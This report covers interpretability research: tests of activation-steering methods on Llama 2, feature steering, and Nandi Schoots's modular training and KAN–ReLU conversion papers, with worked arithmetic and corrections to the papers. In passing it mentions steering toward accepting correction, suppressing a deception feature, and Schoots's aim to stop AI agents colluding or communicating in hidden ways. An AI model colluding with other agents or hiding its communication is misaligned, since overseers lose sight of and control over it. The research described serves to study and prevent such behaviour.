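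Their own test used 50 prompts for each behaviour, each with one continuation that matched the target behaviour and one that opposed it. They measured how steering changed each continuation's rescaled log-likelihood. They focused on the examples where the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the target, and the table gives the average changes for the hardest quarter of examples.

| Method and target | Rise for matching text | Fall for opposing text |
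|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, accepting correction | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-term thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 |

ITI worked in both directions. CAA was supposed to encourage short-term answers but made them slightly less likely, and it seemed effective only because it reduced the likelihood of the opposing answers even more. Pres and colleagues conclude that some of these methods work less well than their inventors reported. The test was small and the model, Llama 2 7B Chat, dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The criticism of multiple-choice tests doesn't depend on the model's age.

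Lubana is third of four authors, with Krueger last. The acknowledgements name the ERA Fellowship, a British research council and University College London.

In a later paper on a related problem, Lubana and co-authors steered single features and checked how other concepts changed. Changing one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings, according to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's *Ekdeep Singh Lubana* page. A developer who suppresses a feature for deception would therefore also have to test the model's other behaviour.

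## Nandi Schoots at Oxford: networks built to be easier to understand

Nandi Schoots would rather change training so that the finished network is easier to study, whereas most of the tools in Lubana's papers examine already-trained models. Her Future of Life Institute profile describes her focus as using the science of deep learning "for model control before and during training". She also wants to find out when two different-looking models compute the same thing, and to prevent AI agents from colluding or communicating in hidden ways.

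Her adviser is Alessandro Abate, who leads the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV) in the university's computer science department. Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, for instance that a controller will never let a boiler overheat. A neural network made of small, separate parts would presumably be easier to verify as well as to understand, though Schoots's papers on neural networks contain no such proofs.

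Schoots did her PhD at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which King's College London runs with Imperial College London. Her supervisors were Peter McBurney at King's and Murray Shanahan, who worked at both Imperial and DeepMind. According to MATS's *Nandi Schoots* page, she was one of the main organisers of the first AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers to the field do research in teams.

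### Dividing a network into modules

A large network would be easier to study one piece at a time, but this only works if the pieces have little effect on each other. In an ordinary network, each unit usually connects to every unit in the next layer.

Others had tried to train networks that divide more easily into separate parts. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, trained small networks this way with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrowed an idea from the brain. They gave every unit a position in space, penalised long connections more than short ones, and let units swap places during training. Tegmark is FLI's president, so FLI had a link to this line of research before it chose Schoots.

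Schoots and her co-authors used a simpler method. In September 2024, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* that the method produced clusters with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten kinds of picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A longer paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, followed in 2025. That July the team retitled it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) and reversed part of the conclusion. They still report smaller circuits, but they no longer think the clusters specialise more than parts of an ordinary network do. Golechha withdrew the 2024 workshop preprint the day after the revision. Schoots is the last author of both papers.

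Their measure of how well a layer divides is called clusterability. Each module contains some of the layer's input units and some of its output units, and clusterability is the share of the layer's squared weights that lies inside modules:

C = (sum of squared weights inside modules) / (sum of all squared weights)

Suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, divided between modules A and B, with these weights:

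| | Output 1 (A) | Output 2 (A) | Output 3 (B) | Output 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (A) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 (A) | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 3 (B) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Input 4 (B) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The squared weights add up to 18 inside A and 15 inside B. Four weights cross between the modules and contribute 1 each, so C is 33/37, or 0.89. If one of the crossing weights grew from 1 to 3, C would fall to 33/45, or 0.73. Squaring makes a single strong link lower C sharply, which is sensible because one strong link can be enough for one module to interfere with another.

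If all the weights were the same size, two equal modules would score 0.5 and four would score 0.25, because those are the shares of connections that would fall inside a module by chance. There are too many possible groupings to try, so Golechha and colleagues used an algorithm that groups units with strong connections, or units whose connections changed together during training. Ordinary networks score little better than chance. For a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, the best division they found into two modules scored about 0.6.

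To make networks more modular, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss − λC

Training lowers the total loss, so it now favours a high C as well as good predictions. (A second version of the formula in the paper has a plus sign, which would penalise clusterability and is clearly not what they meant.) In the main text they set λ, the strength of the reward, to 40, so raising C from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 12. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a prediction loss of only 2.3, so the pressure to form modules is very strong.

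The modules are arbitrary. The team tried starting from the clusters the algorithm had found, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they split each chosen layer into four equal blocks and let the network adapt.

A one-layer transformer adapted easily to having no links between modules in any of its components. It learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, and it solved the task completely. Its internal activity closely resembled what other researchers had found in an ordinary transformer, which suggests that it had learned the same method of adding.

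Language models could also become much more modular. The table shows the clusterability of Pythia-70m, a small open model, before and after two rounds of further training with the extra term.

| Clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

For GPT2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they looked for the highest clusterability each layer could reach without making the model worse. They trained it on Wikipedia text and stopped when clusterability levelled off or its predictions started to get worse. They changed only the matrices that process each position separately, not the attention step.

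### What the modules do

If a model's knowledge of how to make a toxin sat in one module, a developer could study that module by itself or delete it. This works only if modules specialise, and Golechha and colleagues switched modules on and off to test whether they do.

In one test they kept a single cluster running and set the activity of the other three to zero. If the network still recognised trucks, that cluster was sufficient for trucks. In the other test they disabled one cluster and kept the rest. If the network then failed on trucks, the disabled cluster was necessary. One cluster in the modular CIFAR-10 network was both sufficient and necessary for trucks. Another could recognise ships almost by itself and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They suggest this may be because all three have a pointed front.

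When the team divided an ordinary network into arbitrary clusters, those clusters also specialised in certain kinds of picture, so the specialisation can't be credited to the modular training. The team also trained a version of Gemma, a Google language model, with about a billion parameters on chemistry questions. Hardly any of its clusters specialised in a type of question, whether or not the model was modular. The modular version also answered less well, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that overall performance did not fall.

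The GPT-2 results are confusing. When only one module ran at a time, the modular version failed on about 80% of examples, whichever module it was, and the ordinary version did much better. A second chart shows how many modules could handle each example alone. In the main text, the researchers say that for most examples, only one or two of the modular model's modules could. In an appendix, they say the same chart shows that three could. These readings contradict each other, so the chart is not much use as evidence.

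For each kind of picture, the team repeatedly removed connections that made no difference to recognising it, then counted the parameters in the circuit that remained. On average, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters than the modular network's. The team found a similar difference in networks that recognise handwritten digits, but did not try this method on language models because removing connections one by one takes too much computation.

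Modular training pushes some weights towards zero, so a circuit might be smaller only because the network has fewer working weights. Golechha and colleagues rule this out on the grounds that only 1,024 of the CIFAR-10 network's 271,424 parameters run between modules. That number appears to be wrong. The modular layer connects 64 units to 64 others, and with four equal modules, 1,024 of its 4,096 weights lie inside modules and 3,072 run between them. But 3,072 is still only 1.1% of the network's parameters, so their argument holds. The whole modular layer held only 1.5% of the parameters, and nearly all the rest were in an ordinary layer before it.

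It is far from clear that these smaller circuits are easier to understand. Both 10,000 and 16,000 weights are too many for a person to read, and the team did not test whether people or software could explain the modular circuits better. Circuit size is a convenient stand-in for ease of understanding because a program can measure it.

There is also a theoretical argument for modules. A wide layer can represent many more concepts than it has units if each concept gets its own direction in the space of possible activity and the directions barely overlap. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the layer's width. If a layer had room for a trillion, each of four equal modules would have room for about a thousand, or 4,000 in all. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Lubana's papers tested, would then have far fewer candidates to search through. However, a modular network can express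 less, and the team had not yet trained a sparse autoencoder on one.

Golechha and colleagues suspect that dividing the networks at the wrong scale kept the modules from specialising. A simpler reason may be that the extra term discourages links between modules but doesn't discourage two modules from doing the same job. Four modules that each do a little of every task would score as well as four specialists. Gradient routing, another method the paper mentions, avoids this by assigning tasks to parts of the network in advance, but the developer has to know which tasks matter.

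### Converting between two kinds of network

Schoots's other main paper from this period, *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025), is purely mathematical. It shows how to convert one kind of network into another without changing any of its outputs.

In a ReLU network, the ordinary kind, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The function that does this is called ReLU, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−2) = 0. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on each connection instead of a weight, and its units only add. It can still compute other operations, such as multiplication, which needs only sums and squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

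Tegmark and other researchers introduced KANs in 2024 and argued that they are easier to interpret, partly because people can plot each curve. But KANs typically took ten times as long to train as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. Schoots and colleagues therefore propose training a ReLU network and then converting it into a KAN whose curves consist of straight segments.

Converting a ReLU network into a KAN is easy. If a unit's total input is s and one of its outgoing connections has weight 2, that connection passes on 2·ReLU(s). The KAN uses this expression as the connection's curve, which is zero for negative s and rises with slope 2 for positive s. The number of layers and units stays the same. By the paper's count, each use of ReLU adds four parameters, so a network that uses it 100 times gains about 400.

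The other direction takes more work, because each curve has to become a group of ReLU units. Consider a curve that passes through the origin, with slope 1 below 0, slope 3 between 0 and 2, and slope 0 above 2. Three units can reproduce it:

f(x) = −ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

At x = −1, only the first term is active, and f is −1. At x = 1, the second term gives 3. At x = 3, the second term gives 9 and the third subtracts 3, leaving 6. The curve has the same height at x = 2 because this segment is flat. The same method works for any number of segments, with one unit for each.

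The weights printed in the paper's proof of this step are wrong. For the curve above, they give 1 at x = −1 and 9 at x = 3. The theorem still holds because a correct construction exists with the same number of units.

The converted network can be very wide. If a KAN has n units in each layer and its curves have at most k + 1 segments, there are n² curves between one layer and the next, and each needs up to k + 1 ReLU units. The ReLU network therefore needs a width of up to

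n²(k + 1)

and one more layer. For n = 10 and k = 4, ten units become 500.

Schoots and colleagues call the conversion efficient because the number of non-zero parameters does not grow. That is roughly right if the program uses separate matrices for splitting each curve into segments and for adding the segments up. But their proof merges the adding step with the next layer's splitting step. In the example, each of the 500 units in a middle layer would then receive input from 50 units in the previous layer, making 25,000 connections, while the original KAN layer needed about 1,000 numbers.

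They also argue that KANs can make finer distinctions with the same number of parameters. If each of two inputs has its own curve with three straight segments, the sum of the curves can divide the plane into nine regions, each with its own linear rule. The maximum number of regions grows very quickly with more units and layers. But the comparison is between these upper limits. A trained network may have far fewer regions than its limit, and more regions do not make it easier to understand.

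The conversion is most useful for applying mathematical tools developed for one kind of network to the other. Researchers have studied the linear regions and symmetries of ReLU networks for years, and they can now use that work to study KANs.

The claim that converting a ReLU network to a KAN makes it easier to read is much weaker. Every curve in the converted network is a straight line or a line with one bend, and all the curves leaving a given unit have the same basic shape multiplied by different weights. Plotting them shows almost nothing that is not already in the list of weights. A KAN trained from the start might learn a recognisable curve, such as a rough parabola, but the conversion only rewrites what the ReLU network has learned. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that even a real KAN's curves can have too many pieces to interpret easily.

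### Funding and later work

Neither paper credits the fellowship, though the stipend may still have paid for Schoots's time. The KAN paper acknowledges a British research council grant for the doctoral centre where she had studied, and the latest version of the modularity paper has no acknowledgements. The 2024 workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots lists her at King's and Imperial, while the KAN paper, which she and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2025, lists her at Oxford. She probably moved to Oxford in late 2024 or early 2025.

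ML Anthology's *Schoots, Nandi* page lists one other publication from 2025 and none from 2026. The 2025 publication is a survey of open problems in interpretability with 29 authors, including Tegmark. The page omits the 2025 modularity paper, so it may be missing other work too. FLI and MATS both still list Schoots at Oxford, and a fellowship that began in late 2024 could run until late 2027.
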